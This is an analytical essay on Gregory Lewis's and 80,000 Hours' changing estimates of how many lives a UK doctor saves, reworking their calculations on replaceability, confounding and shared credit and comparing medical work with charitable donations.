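# How many lives a doctor saves: Gregory Lewis's estimates and 80,000 Hours' advice on medicine

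## The question, the units and the health an average doctor provides

80,000 Hours is a British non-profit organisation that researches how people can do good with their careers. It is named after the rough number of hours in a working life. According to its career guide, one of its founders' first questions was how much difference a single person can make. Medicine was the natural test because so many people who want to help others become doctors. In 2012 the founders worked with Gregory Lewis, an early reader who studied medicine at Cambridge, to estimate how much health a person adds by becoming a doctor in the United Kingdom. The published estimate was first about 20 lives over a career, then about 5, and is now one or two.

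*How many lives does a doctor save?* quotes the personal statement Lewis sent to medical schools at 17, which gave as his motive "a desire I have to help others". The statement added that his abilities suited medicine better than any other work he could do, though he had not compared medicine with the alternatives. Stafforini's 2015 interview with him, *How can doctors do the most good?*, gives the reasoning behind that claim: Lewis was good at science and wanted to do good, and doctors are good at science and want to do good, so he should be a doctor. He later searched the research literature, expecting health systems to have worked out what they gain from having more doctors, but found almost nothing.

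Lewis first gave his own answer in three blog posts, which 80,000 Hours published in August and September 2012. He credits Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the organisation, with essentially writing the third, on whether a new doctor just takes another applicant's place. 80,000 Hours' *Medical careers*, a review of medicine as a career, followed in July 2015 and gives a figure of four years of healthy life for each year a doctor works. Lewis wrote most of that too, according to 80,000 Hours' *If you want to save lives, should you study medicine?* (2015). The career guide multiplies four by a 35-year career to get 140 healthy years, or about 5 lives. It attributes this number to the 2012 collaboration, but the number in the 2012 posts was more than four times as large. Lewis (2023) began a full rewrite of the series in July 2023 with *How many lives does a doctor save? (Part 1)*. The second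 instalment, 80,000 Hours' *How many lives does a doctor save? (Part 2)*, contains the current estimate of one or two lives.

### Years of health and lives saved

Health economists need a common measure for treatments that prolong life and treatments that only make it more comfortable. A quality-adjusted life year (QALY) is a gain of one year of life in full health. A disability-adjusted life year (DALY) is one year of healthy life lost to early death or illness, so a doctor does good by averting DALYs. The DALY scale gives each condition a disability weight between 0 (full health) and 1 (no better than death). Moderate dementia has a weight of 0.377, so ten years with it count as 3.77 years lost. Moderate arthritis of the knee has a weight of 0.079.

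These weights are contentious. In the rewrite for 80,000 Hours, Lewis notes that people who have a condition usually rate it as less severe than the general public does. Taken literally, the scale also implies that five extra years for a person with dementia are worth only about three for someone without it. Lewis does not try to settle these issues, and his estimate needs only a rough allowance for quality of life. At that level of precision, a QALY gained and a DALY averted are also interchangeable, although their definitions differ in detail.

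Lewis converts years into lives by dividing by 30, a rate that the World Bank also uses, according to 80,000 Hours. He has in mind a person who would die now without help but would live into their 60s with it. But the same rate applies however the years are spread among patients, so a doctor who gives two more good years to each of fifteen patients in their eighties also counts as saving one life.

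### What medicine can take credit for

An average doctor can account for only a share of what medicine as a whole achieves, so the estimate has to start with that total. Life expectancy in the UK has risen from about 40 to about 80 since the 1800s, and the largest part of the gain came from fewer deaths in childhood. About 15% of British babies born in 1900 died before their first birthday, compared with about 0.4% now. Lewis attributes most of the gain in life expectancy to food, sanitation, education, safer work and the wealth that paid for them.

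His main example is tuberculosis. According to figures that 80,000 Hours takes from the medical historian Thomas McKeown, deaths from the disease fell by about 30% before anyone had identified the bacterium, by about 80% before doctors had effective drugs and by about 90% before vaccination. Treatment therefore did not cause most of this decline. The US death rate from infectious disease had likewise already halved when Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928. US life expectancy reached 70 by 1960, before health spending grew greatly, and had risen only to 77 by 2020.

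Such timing shows that medicine did not cause the early fall, but not that it did little afterwards. Bunker, Frazier and Mosteller (1994), in *Improving Health*, also citing McKeown, put the fall in tuberculosis deaths before effective treatment even higher, at 90%. Yet the disease was still killing about 40,000 Americans a year when streptomycin arrived in 1948, and deaths then fell much faster. Bunker and colleagues accept McKeown's calculation that treatment accounts for 51% of the fall from that point on.

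Two American experiments, the RAND Health Insurance Experiment and the Oregon Medicaid experiment, come closer to a direct test. Both randomly chose some people to get cheaper or free care, and researchers compared their health with that of people who were not chosen. In Oregon, 89,824 residents entered a lottery in 2008 for the right to apply for Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. *Heterogeneity within the Oregon Health Insurance Experiment* uses data from the 12,229 participants who answered an in-person survey by October 2010, so the follow-up was about two years at most.

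The experiments found little evidence of better physical health. According to 80,000 Hours, blood pressure and cholesterol in Oregon were better in the insured group, but none of the differences were statistically significant. In the RAND experiment, free care showed some sign of helping the people at highest risk, but most other measures did not change. Mental health was the exception, as *Preventing depression in high-income countries* reports that the Oregon winners had a 10% higher probability of screening negative for depression in the first year. The average for blood pressure may also hide a benefit to some people, since *The High-benefit Approach* describes a reanalysis in which one subgroup improved while others did not.

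Lewis concedes that these experiments had limited statistical power, so they could easily miss a real effect. Even a large sample contains few people with any particular disease, and he thinks blood pressure is about the only measure for which the numbers were adequate. But he also notes that free care was a large gift, worth between a third and two thirds of a poorer household's income, and that the same sum in cash might have done more for health. The experiments changed the price of care, and people who lost the Oregon lottery could still go to an emergency department. The results therefore tell us more about the effect of extra care on people who already have some than about the total effect of medicine. This makes them better evidence about an additional doctor than about the average one.

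Lewis grants that treatment accounts for nearly all the progress against some diseases. Before insulin, type 1 diabetes killed children within a couple of years. People who have it now live about ten years less than those who don't, and greater wealth and better nutrition did not cause this improvement. Smallpox and polio declined dramatically after vaccines were introduced, and many experts attribute a significant part of the last 50 years' progress against heart disease and cancer to doctors and their drugs.

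Such successes don't add up to more because each disease affects a limited number of people. Bunker and colleagues estimate that medical care gives American diabetics of all kinds an average of 25 more years of life, but that this gain raises the life expectancy of the whole population by only six months. The virtual elimination of polio and tetanus adds about three weeks. Gains are also limited in old age, because an 80-year-old who survives cancer will probably die of something else before long.

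### The average doctor, calculated twice

These figures come from what Bunker and colleagues call an inventory. They picked conditions that were common enough to affect national life expectancy, for which American death rates had fallen and trials had usually shown a treatment to work. For each condition, they estimated how much longer patients lived because of treatment, averaged that gain over the whole population and added up the results. They estimated that preventive services such as immunisation and screening added 18 or 19 months to life expectancy, and curative ones 44 or 45. The total is a little over five years, out of a rise of about 30 years during the century.

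Where diet or exercise had improved alongside treatment, Bunker and his co-authors had to guess how much of the gain came from medicine, and they warn that "best guess may not mean good guess". They also declined to put a single number on quality of life, because relief from migraine and a new hip cannot be measured on one scale. Lewis nevertheless attributes to Bunker a second total of five years free of disability, which is not in the 1994 article and presumably comes from Bunker's other work.

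In 2012 Lewis took 5.25 years of added life, the middle of a range, and subtracted 0.75 for the harm that medicine itself causes. That left 4.5. He then counted the five years free of disability at half value, which added 2.5 and brought the total to 7 QALYs per person. The UK had about 62.6 million people and 171,824 doctors, so:

7 QALYs × 62,641,000 people ÷ 171,824 doctors ≈ 2,552 QALYs per doctor

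Dividing by 30 gives 85 lives, which Lewis rounds to about 90.

The 2023 version has the same structure with simpler inputs. Lewis counts five years of added life, no longer subtracts anything for medical harm, and values the five years of relief from illness at a quarter of their length. That makes 5 + 1.25 = 6.25 DALYs averted per person. With 3 doctors for every 1,000 people:

6.25 DALYs × 1,000 people ÷ 3 doctors ≈ 2,100 DALYs per doctor

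This comes to 70 lives, or a couple for each year of a 40-year career.

Lewis lowered the disability weight from 0.5 in 2012 to 0.25 in 2023 because he first wanted an upper limit and later a typical value. The limit was 0.5 because very few conditions, and none of the most common ones, have a higher weight, so relieving them for a year could not be worth more than half a healthy year. He chose 0.25 after looking over the weights of the untreated conditions that Bunker lists as medicine's successes. He describes this as playing "very fast and loose" and considers anything between 0.1 and 0.5 defensible. The choice has little effect on the result because most of the total comes from longer life. Across that whole range, the 2023 method yields between about 1,830 and 2,500 DALYs per doctor. Nearly half of the drop from 2,552 to 2,100 comes from dividing by 3 doctors per 1,000 people instead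 of the earlier 2.74.

Lewis considers both results too high because treatments tend to work better in trials than in ordinary practice, the years that medicine adds in old age are rarely years of full health, and doctors share the work with nurses and many others. He also warns against using an average to choose a career, since one more doctor adds less than the average existing doctor.

The division itself supplies a further reason, which neither version takes into account. Seven QALYs is what medicine gives one person over a lifetime of about 80 years. The 171,824 doctors are those at work at one moment, and each of them practises for about 43 years, the career length that Lewis uses elsewhere in the 2012 posts. One generation of doctors cannot look after anybody from birth to death at 80. Each post needs nearly two doctors in succession to cover that span, and the 438 million QALYs belong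 to all of them. Credited to a single career, the figure becomes:

2,552 QALYs × 43 ÷ 80 ≈ 1,370 QALYs per career

That is about 46 lives, compared with the 85 implied by the printed figure. The 2023 version assumes a 40-year career, so the correction exactly halves its estimate, to about 1,040 DALYs, or 35 lives. The typical doctor then saves a little under one life a year rather than a couple. The correction assumes that the population and the number of doctors stay constant, but both have changed in the UK, so "about half" is as precise as the correction can be.

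The same problem affects two of the 2012 estimates for an additional doctor, which multiply a small change in life expectancy by the entire population and attribute the result to one career. It does not affect estimates based on national DALY rates, because statisticians count those DALYs year by year, so multiplying the annual figure by the length of a career gives the right total.

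## What one more doctor adds

In the rewrite for 80,000 Hours, Lewis says he left no "Greg-shaped hole" in the health service when he stopped practising. His colleagues took over his most important tasks and made time for them by dropping the least important of their own, so patients lost only the least valuable work. The reverse happens when a doctor joins. Because other doctors were already treating the emergencies, a better-staffed emergency department responds to major cases a little quicker or treats minor injuries a little better. Each additional doctor therefore adds less health than the one before, which economists call diminishing marginal returns.

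In his essay *Saving the world and healing the sick*, written about 18 months into his medical career, Lewis could think of one occasion when he might have saved a life. A 92-year-old woman on a respiratory ward suddenly became breathless while the more senior doctor on call was busy with someone even sicker. Lewis treated her and she recovered, but he thinks another doctor might have reached her in time if he had not been there.

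Comparisons between countries show the same pattern on a larger scale. In Lewis's 2023 graph, the burden of disease falls steeply as the number of doctors rises from 0 to 50 per 100,000 people, and it hardly changes at the UK's level of about 300. The same may be true within the United States. According to *Competition and quality of care under regulated fees*, Krakauer and colleagues found in Medicare data that the supply of doctors had a negligible effect on mortality except where it was very low. *Physician care access plays a significant role* instead reports that life expectancy rises with the number of doctors along a power curve with no plateau. Such a curve can keep rising while getting flatter, so this finding is compatible with diminishing returns, and the effect of one more British doctor depends on how flat the curve is at about 300 doctors per 100,000 people.

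### The 2012 estimates

Lewis first plotted life expectancy against the number of doctors in each country, using World Bank data. He fitted a hyperbola, a curve that climbs quickly and then levels off towards a ceiling. If D is the number of doctors per 1,000 people, the curve is:

Years of life added = 30.8 × D ÷ (0.168 + D)

The years are counted above a baseline of 47, British life expectancy in 1900, which Lewis used as a stand-in for life without medicine. The UK had 2.743 doctors per 1,000 people. According to the curve, adding one doctor raises life expectancy by about five minutes, or about 610 years across 62.6 million people. Lewis then multiplied by 14/9 to get 950 QALYs, because he had earlier credited medicine with five healthy years from relief of disability for every nine years of longer life.

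The curve implies that British doctors add 29 years of life expectancy, but in his estimate for the average doctor, Lewis attributed only about five years to the whole of medicine. Most of the 29 years must come from other things that countries with many doctors also have. Lewis warned about this confounding, since richer countries can afford both more doctors and better food, schooling and hygiene. Scaling the curve down so that doctors account for only five years would cut the effect of one more doctor from 950 QALYs to about 160.

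To reduce this problem, he ran a regression on data from the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. A regression estimates how much each of several factors contributes when the others stay the same, and his factors were national income, health spending per person and the number of doctors. One more doctor per 1,000 people was associated with 0.433 more years of life expectancy, which Lewis converts into about 670 QALYs per additional doctor. However, the 95% confidence interval for this coefficient included zero, and Lewis acknowledged that the analysis could not show with confidence that more doctors lengthened life at all. The regression also holds health spending constant, and that spending includes doctors' pay. It therefore compares countries with the same spending, where those with more doctors have less of everything else. This could hide some of the benefit of adding a doctor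 without cutting other spending.

Finally, Lewis fitted a curve to World Health Organization (WHO) figures for DALYs per 100,000 people. This gave 645 DALYs averted per career, or 15 a year for 43 years. The lifetime-versus-career correction would reduce the other two estimates to about 510 and 360, but it does not apply to this one.

Lewis averaged the three results to get 760 QALYs, or about 25 lives. Judging by "the degree of noise in the data", he put the 95% confidence interval at 600 to 920. That is far too narrow. One of the three estimates, 950, is outside it. The OECD regression's own confidence interval included zero and, because it was symmetrical, also included 1,350 QALYs. Averaging reduces error when the errors are independent, but all three methods compare countries and assume that the association between doctors and health is causal. If that assumption is wrong, all three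 estimates are wrong in the same direction. By early 2015, in the essay about his first 18 months as a doctor, Lewis put the figure at about 150 QALYs, a quarter of the interval's lower limit.

A simpler calculation in the same 2012 posts had already produced a similar number. The National Health Service (NHS) is willing to pay at most £20,000 to £30,000 for a treatment that gains one QALY. If extra money buys health at about that rate, a doctor's salary should too:

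£69,952 a year × 43 years ÷ £25,000 per QALY ≈ 120 QALYs

Lewis set this estimate of 120 aside because it assumes that the NHS can move money freely between salaries and treatments and is good at judging which does more. But each of his later figures is closer to 120 than to any of the three estimates he preferred.

The agreement may be partly luck, because the spending limit is a rule for approving new treatments, not a measurement of what the NHS gets for its money. *How effective is marginal healthcare expenditure?* estimates that the NHS gains a QALY for every £5,000 to £10,000 of additional spending. At those prices, Lewis's formula gives 300 to 600 QALYs per career. That probably overstates what a doctor adds, since a salary is not the full cost of employing one and the extra spending also pays for nurses, drugs and equipment.

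### How 645 became 100

The 2015 review gave the next published estimate, that one more doctor adds four years of healthy life per year of work, or 140 over a career. *Can one person make a difference?*, a chapter of 80,000 Hours' career guide, calls four an optimistic estimate. It also allows for much more uncertainty than the 2012 posts did, saying only that the true figure is unlikely to be more than ten times higher than 140.

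For the numerical work, the review for 80,000 Hours cites a draft paper by Lewis, which appears to be *How much good does a doctor do?*. That paper's AI-generated abstract gives a range of 3 to 15 DALYs averted per doctor per year, depending on the method. The top of the range matches the 2012 estimate from WHO data (15 × 43 = 645), and four is near the bottom. The review describes analyses with and without corrections for wealth and education, so four probably reflects the corrected ones, but neither the review nor the abstract explains how Lewis got from the range to four.

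In 2023 Lewis returned to the uncorrected curve and got a much lower answer than in 2012. The formula that reproduces his results is:

DALYs per 100,000 people = 500,000 ÷ (8.96 + doctors per 100,000 people) + 25,060

With 300 doctors, this formula gives 26,678 DALYs a year, and with 301 it gives about 26,673, so the additional doctor averts about 5 DALYs a year, or 200 over a 40-year career. The formula printed in the article is evidently missing a zero, with 50,000 in place of 500,000, but Lewis's calculation is correct. The printed version would give about 25,222 DALYs with 300 doctors, and an additional doctor would avert only half a DALY a year.

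Lewis does not explain why a similar method gave 645 DALYs in 2012 and 200 in 2023. The later version uses more doctors per person and a slightly shorter career. Putting the 2012 values into the 2023 curve raises the result to about 270, so these changes explain only about 70 of the 445 DALY difference. The rest must come from different data or a different fit.

The choice of curve could change the estimate threefold. Lewis argues that it matters little, because any plausible curve will be very flat at the UK's level, but nobody could tell a slope of 5 from a slope of 15 by eye on a graph that runs from about 25,000 to 80,000 DALYs. The slope at 300 doctors also depends heavily on the data from poor countries, which determine how sharply the hyperbola bends. Like the life-expectancy curve, this curve exaggerates what doctors do. It implies that having the UK's number of doctors, rather than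 none, reduces a country's ill health by two thirds.

Lewis therefore added controls, in a regression he had done for his master's dissertation. He chose the factors in advance: doctors, wealth, education, sanitation and inequality. Where no single measure was adequate, he combined several. Education, for example, could include adult literacy, completion of primary school and entry to higher education. He filled gaps in the data with statistical estimates. He also took the logarithm of national income, because an extra dollar is associated with a smaller improvement in health in richer countries.

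With these controls, the estimated effect of an additional doctor fell by about half, to 2.5 DALYs a year or 100 per career, and was not statistically significant. An interval centred on 2.5 that includes zero must also extend to at least 5, so the data are compatible with both no effect and the full effect in the uncorrected curve. Lewis points out that there are only about 200 countries to compare and that doctors, income, schooling and sanitation tend to rise together. Leaving out an important factor would attribute its effects to doctors, but including too many factors would fit the model to noise.

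Castillo-Laborde ran similar regressions on the WHO's figures for 2004 in *Human resources for health and burden of disease* (2011). Countries with more doctors had a lower burden of disease after adjustment for national income, and also after adjustment for inequality. The association was no longer statistically significant when the model included rural access to clean water. For non-communicable diseases, such as cancer and heart disease, countries with more doctors had a higher burden. Castillo-Laborde suspects that factors missing from the model, such as lifestyle, explain this odd result. This result matters for the UK because non-communicable diseases cause most ill health in rich countries, whereas a worldwide average largely reflects what doctors do about infectious disease in countries with few doctors.

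### Evidence from within countries

Comparing areas within one country avoids differences between health systems and reduces differences in wealth. Most such studies report changes in life expectancy. Multiplying the gain by the number of people for each additional doctor, then dividing by the length of a life, gives an annual figure in the units of Lewis's estimates. This figure counts only length of life, so it leaves out any benefit from living more comfortably.

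Baker, Levene and colleagues (2024), in *Does shortage of GPs matter?*, compared 6,489 general practices in England. After adjustment for deprivation, region, ethnicity and other factors, one more full-time GP per 1,000 patients went with 0.57 more years of life expectancy for women and 0.50 for men. For women, the conversion is:

0.57 years × 1,000 patients ÷ 83.3 years ≈ 6.8 life-years per GP per year

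That is well over twice Lewis's 2.5. But in the same regression, one more practice nurse per 1,000 patients was associated with 0.64 fewer years for women and 0.81 fewer for men. If this were causal, each additional nurse would shorten patients' lives by a total of 8 to 10 years annually. Baker and colleagues attribute this result to practices in deprived areas employing more nurses. If deprivation still distorts the result for nurses after the adjustment, it could also have produced the result for GPs. Baker and colleagues advise against drawing any causal conclusion.

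Estimates from American data are higher still. Across 3,142 US counties between 2005 and 2015, life expectancy rose with the supply of both primary care doctors and specialists, after adjusting for poverty, education, smoking, obesity and many other factors. The supply of primary care doctors had no significant association with deaths from violence, which it should barely affect. This is what one would expect if the adjustments had worked.

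| Comparison | Difference in life expectancy | Life-years per doctor per year |
|---|---|---|
| England: one more GP per 1,000 patients | 0.50 to 0.57 years | 6 to 7 |
| US counties: ten more specialists per 100,000 people | 19.2 days | 7 |
| US counties: ten more primary care doctors per 100,000 people | 51.5 days | 18 |
| The same, using an instrumental variable | 88.9 days | 31 |
| US hospital referral regions: ten more primary care doctors per 100,000 people | 157.5 days | 55 |

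An instrumental variable is something that changes the number of doctors but should not affect health in any other way. Here it came from a federal programme that forgives part of the student debt of doctors who enter public service. The sum is fixed, so it buys more in counties where living costs are low. Changes in local purchasing power predicted changes in the supply of primary care doctors. But purchasing power could also affect health directly, for example through what people can afford to eat, in which case the method fails.

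The largest figures in the table are hard to believe. A doctor who added 55 life-years a year would add 2,200 over a 40-year career, about twice the corrected estimate for the *average* British doctor. Diminishing returns imply that an additional doctor adds less than the average one, so either the estimate for the average is much too low or confounding has inflated the American results. The county result for primary care also lost statistical significance when the count included nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

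Older American studies disagree about specialists. Macinko, Starfield and Shi, in *Quantifying the Benefits of Primary Care Physician Supply in the United States*, reanalysed ten studies and found that having more primary care doctors was associated with better health on measures from infant mortality to cancer. *Effects Of Specialist Supply* reports the same for primary care in 28 of 35 comparisons, but it links more specialists to higher mortality in 25 of 35, although only two of those results were statistically significant. The studies probably disagree because specialists work in places that differ in ways the adjustments miss, rather than because specialists shorten lives in one dataset and lengthen them in another.

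An English study also used an instrumental variable and found an even larger effect. *Are General Practitioners Good for Endogenous Supply and Health* is an early version of a paper by Gravelle, Morris and Sutton, which Healthcare Economist's *Are Family Physicians Good for You?* (2008) summarises. In a simple comparison of areas, GP supply had a positive but statistically insignificant effect on self-reported health. The effect became much larger, and significant, when the researchers used only the variation in supply that came from age-related payments to GPs. They estimated that QALYs from an additional GP cost £527 to £5,740 each. At the salary in Lewis's 2012 calculation, that is roughly 12 to 130 QALYs a year. The upper end would exceed 5,000 QALYs in a career, more than twice even the uncorrected figure for an average doctor. Age also affects health directly, so the method depends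 on adjusting for it properly, although Healthcare Economist reports that the results held up under different adjustments.

Other evidence suggests the effect is small. *Government health expenditures and health outcome nexus* finds that more doctors improve health in OECD countries, where Lewis's 2012 regression had found no clear effect. But it cites a study in which 1% more doctors reduced mortality by only 0.08 deaths per 100,000 people. In the UK, 1% is three doctors per 100,000, so if the figure covers deaths from all causes, each extra doctor would prevent about one death in a 40-year career. *More Doctors, better health?* finds no evidence that doctors added by a government programme in Brazil affected mortality or hospital admissions on average.

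*When a Doctor Falls from the Sky* (2023) reports the only randomised experiment among these studies. Some Nigerian communities received a new doctor at their local health centre, where less highly trained staff had previously provided the care. Early infant mortality fell by about 20% in those communities, according to Healthcare Economist, but did not measurably decrease in communities that received another mid-level health worker. Confounding cannot easily explain this result, so additional doctors can save lives where there are few of them. The result is only weak evidence about the effect of another doctor in the UK, which already has 300 per 100,000 people.

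Lewis is "pretty sure" that his estimates are approaching the true value "from above", so that better analysis will keep lowering them. His own estimates have fallen, but in studies within England and within the United States, trying to remove confounding with an instrumental variable raised the estimate. Confounding can hide a benefit as well as exaggerate one. If a health service sends more doctors to places where people are sicker, doctors will look less useful than they are. In a note to the 2023 article, Lewis writes that he hopes his regression has "not too much directional bias", and an estimate without such bias is as likely to rise as to fall.

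Lewis still expects two reductions to the estimate, one for the work of other health staff and one for the applicant who would otherwise have taken the place. Both concern how much of the benefit to credit to one person's choice of career, so they give no reason to think that 2.5 DALYs a year is too high for the effect of an additional doctor. The English figure of 6 or 7 is about as defensible, but neither figure is secure enough to rule out an effect close to zero.

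## Replacement, shared credit and the comparison with donations

An applicant who gets into medical school does not necessarily add a doctor to the country, because someone else might otherwise have taken the place. The blog post *Replaceability* (2012) gives the example of a surgeon who performs two life-saving operations a week from age 25 to 70, or about 4,000. If she retires at 47, her colleagues work a little more while the hospital hires a replacement, and other surgeons save the 2,000 people she would have operated on. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* (2014) therefore measures a person's impact as the difference between what happens if they take a job and what happens if they don't. On that measure, the effect of deciding to become a doctor can be very different from the effect of adding one more doctor.

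### Todd's 0.8 of a doctor

In his part of Lewis's 2012 posts, Todd made the first attempt to get from the effect of an extra doctor to the effect of one person's choice to become a doctor. He started from the estimate that one more doctor adds 760 QALYs. But the NHS has a limited budget, the law limits places at medical school, and there are more good applicants than places. Todd wrote that if all doctors were equally skilled, a new one would displace an equal and have no impact. He gave two reasons why the real effect is greater than zero.

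When more people are willing to be doctors, the NHS can pay each of them slightly less and hire slightly more. How many more depends on elasticities, which measure how strongly employers and workers respond to a change in pay. Todd assumed that a 1% cut in pay leads employers to create 0.5% more posts and 0.75% of doctors to leave. The 0.75% figure is an average for all occupations, because he had none for doctors. He concluded that each entrant adds 0.6 of a doctor to the total and displaces 0.4 of an existing one.

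His elasticities give the reverse. Suppose the number of willing doctors rises by 1%, and pay then falls by x% until posts and doctors match again:

0.5x = 1 − 0.75x, so x = 0.8

Posts increase by 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4%, and 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6% of doctors leave. Each entrant therefore adds 0.4 of a doctor and displaces 0.6. Todd doesn't show his working, but he seems to have mistaken the share displaced for the share added. His 0.6 would be about right if the NHS spent a fixed sum on doctors' pay, so that a 1% pay cut paid for 1% more doctors. The same method would then give 1 ÷ 1.75 = 0.57. A fixed budget is close to the process he describes in words, but it doesn't match the elasticity he says he used.

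The second reason is skill. If the NHS loses its weaker doctors when better ones arrive, an entrant improves the average. With perfect selection, the entrant would displace the very worst of about 200,000 doctors. Todd estimated that this person does about as much harm as an average doctor does good, mostly by getting in colleagues' way. Real selection is much less precise, so he assumed that the displaced doctors come from the bottom tenth and achieve 55% of the average:

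1 − 0.4 × 0.55 ≈ 0.8 of a doctor

0.8 × 760 ≈ 600 QALYs, or 20 lives

This was the published result. With 0.6 of a doctor displaced, the same assumption gives:

1 − 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.67 of a doctor

0.67 × 760 ≈ 510 QALYs, or 17 lives

The recalculated figures are not in the 2012 posts. The corrected split changes the best guess only slightly, because an entrant who displaces more people also displaces more weak doctors, but it widens the range. Todd gave 360 to 1,300 QALYs, with the low end assuming no selection for skill and the high end assuming perfect selection. The corrected range is about 240 to 1,470.

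A bigger problem is that the two halves of the argument make different assumptions about which doctors leave. The first assumes that doctors leave because pay has fallen, so those with the best alternatives go. The second assumes that the NHS decides whom to lose. Nothing suggests that people with good alternatives are bad doctors, and if they are average, no skill correction is needed. An entrant then adds the equivalent of 0.4 of a doctor, which is about 300 QALYs or 10 lives.

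Todd also thought that a doctor in the top tenth would be worth 1.6 ordinary additional doctors. He converted this to 1,050 QALYs, although 1.6 × 760 is about 1,200. Lewis was more sceptical about brilliant clinicians by the time of 80,000 Hours' *How many lives does a doctor save? (Part 3)*. Nobody can do a heart transplant in half an hour, and good medicine mostly means following the usual protocol. He imagines a surgeon ten times better than average, who loses 2% of transplant patients instead of 20%. Even this surgeon saves only 18 more patients in every hundred. Applicants also cannot reliably predict that they will be exceptional.

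### Fixed places and shared credit

The rewrite for 80,000 Hours considers competition for medical school places instead of using the labour-market model. Schools have a roughly fixed number of places and entry is competitive, so if one person doesn't apply, someone else takes the place. Lewis thinks his estimate of 2.5 DALYs a year still makes sense for people who are already medical students or doctors. For someone thinking of applying, he suggests dividing it by at least two, because the benefit of their applying is that schools can choose from a slightly larger pool and end up with slightly better doctors.

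Dividing by two implies that the next applicant in line would have been half as good a doctor, which seems too low for someone who only just missed a place. If the runner-up would have been 90% as good, the right divisor is ten. In Lewis's transplant example, 80 of an ordinary surgeon's patients survive for every 98 of the star's, so even the star's replacement would achieve about 80% as much. Years before the rewrite, 80,000 Hours had already decided that it had given replaceability too much weight in general. Its *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) explains that many skilled jobs would otherwise stay empty. A place at medical school is much less likely to go unfilled.

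Lewis again divides by at least two to account for the work of nurses, laboratory staff and everyone else in healthcare, because he would be surprised if doctors deserved more credit than all of them put together.

Splitting the credit for lives saved is reasonable for the average doctor, because the calculation credited doctors with the whole benefit of medicine. It is harder to justify for an additional doctor. Suppose an operation needs both a surgeon and an anaesthetist, and the patient will die if either is missing. Each makes a difference of one life, though together they save only one. Splitting the credit avoids counting the patient twice, but someone deciding whether to become a surgeon needs to know that the patient would die without one.

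Confounding is a better reason to reduce the estimate somewhat. Lewis's regression had no separate factor for nurses or other staff. If countries with more doctors also have more nurses, some of the 2.5 DALYs is due to the nurses, and a doctor who arrives without them will add less. The size of the correction would depend on how closely the numbers of doctors and nurses move together, not on Lewis's view about who deserves the credit.

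The two divisions leave 2.5 ÷ 2 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.6 DALYs a year, or 25 DALYs over 40 years, which is slightly less than one life. Lewis instead settles on "something like one DALY" a year and one or two lives per career. His estimate is a little higher than his divisors imply, though he had described them as minimums.

He also warns that the reasoning assumes everyone else carries on as before. If everyone who wanted to be a doctor in the UK read his posts and did something else, an additional doctor would eventually be worth far more. Lewis doubts his posts would persuade that many people. Competition for places would also limit the effect at first, since other applicants would replace the first people put off.

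The published bottom lines therefore answer somewhat different questions:

| | 2012 | 2015 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy years per career | 600 | 140 | about 40 |
| Lives per career | 20 | 5 | 1 to 2 |
| Allows for diminishing returns? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Allows for wealth and similar factors? | In one of three estimates | Probably | Yes |
| Allows for replacement by another applicant? | Yes, multiplies by 0.8 | No | Yes, divides by at least 2 |
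| Allows for other staff's share? | No | No | Yes, divides by at least 2 |

Between 2012 and 2023, the headline estimate of lives saved fell by a factor of 15, from 20 to 5 and then to one or two. The estimates for one additional doctor, before any allowance for replacement or shared credit, fell by a factor of about eight, from 760 to 140 to 100. Most of the first drop in the headline figure reflects a lower estimate of an additional doctor's effect, while most of the second comes from the two rough divisions by two.

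### Donations

Lewis set every version of the estimate beside what a doctor could achieve by giving money away. In 2012 he took the average doctor's salary and supposed that the doctor gave 10% of it to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes insecticide-treated bed nets. He put the cost of a QALY there at $25, or about £16:

£69,952 a year × 10% × 43 years ≈ £300,794

£300,794 ÷ £16 per QALY ≈ 18,800 QALYs

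That is around 630 lives, or about 30 times the benefit of the 600 QALYs from clinical work. At the same price, a gift of £10,000 would do as much good as a medical career. Lewis warned in a footnote that a charity tends to fund its best opportunities first, so money given later might achieve less.

The 2023 comparison uses Lewis's first year as a junior doctor. He had joined Giving What We Can, whose members pledge to give to charity, and he donated about £10,000 that year. Half went to speculative research, which he leaves out because its effect is too hard to quantify. The other £5,000, or about $8,000, saved 1.6 lives at $5,000 per life. His medical work that year averted perhaps 2.5 DALYs, or a little under 0.1 of a life. Lewis says the donations did more than ten times as much good as his medical work; the ratio is 19 using the unrounded figures.

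The estimated cost of saving a life by donation had meanwhile risen far higher. At 30 QALYs to a life, $25 per QALY is $750 per life, which was low even for 2012. *Replaceability*, from April of that year, says that matching the surgeon's 4,000 lives would take $200,000 a year for forty years, or $2,000 per life. *Updated References & Errata*, MacAskill's notes to his book *Doing Good Better*, gives $3,400 for the 2015 edition and $5,100 for the new one, which is more than six times the $750 figure.

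The estimates of lives saved by donating and by working as a doctor both fell, so the ratio between them changed much less than either estimate. At $5,000 per life, the £300,794 from 2012 would save about 94 lives instead of 630. One additional doctor saves 3.3 lives on the 2023 regression instead of 25. Donating is then 28 times as effective as the work of an additional doctor, compared with 25 times on the 2012 inputs. With the published final estimates, which include the extra divisions, the ratio rises from about 30 to about 70.

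Current prices are similar. GiveWell, an American organisation that looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar, estimates in *Our Top Charities* that saving a life costs $3,500 through vitamin A supplements, $4,000 through preventive malaria medicine, $4,500 through payments that encourage vaccination and $5,500 through bed nets. MacAskill reports that British doctors earn an average of £74,297 a year, or about $4 million over 42 years. Donating a tenth of that would save between 76 and 120 lives.

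These are averages of grants made from 2022 to 2024, and GiveWell (2021) explains why the next donation may do less. In its hypothetical example, a charity spends its first $1 million where malaria is worst, saving lives for $5,000 each, and its next $2 million where saving a life costs $8,000. Donors can also replace one another. If someone gives $50 to a programme that GiveWell was going to fund anyway, GiveWell has $50 more for the next programme on its list. So both corrections that Lewis and Todd applied to doctors apply to donors too. GiveWell tries to include some of this displacement in its estimates, for example when a charity's work leads a government to spend less.

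The price will probably keep rising. Reid (2026) announces in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* that the grant-maker Coefficient Giving will provide $4.5 billion for GiveWell's recommendations over three years. In 2025, GiveWell directed $427 million in total. Reid accepts that more money lowers the value of the marginal grant, but expects GiveWell to keep finding more good opportunities than it can fund.

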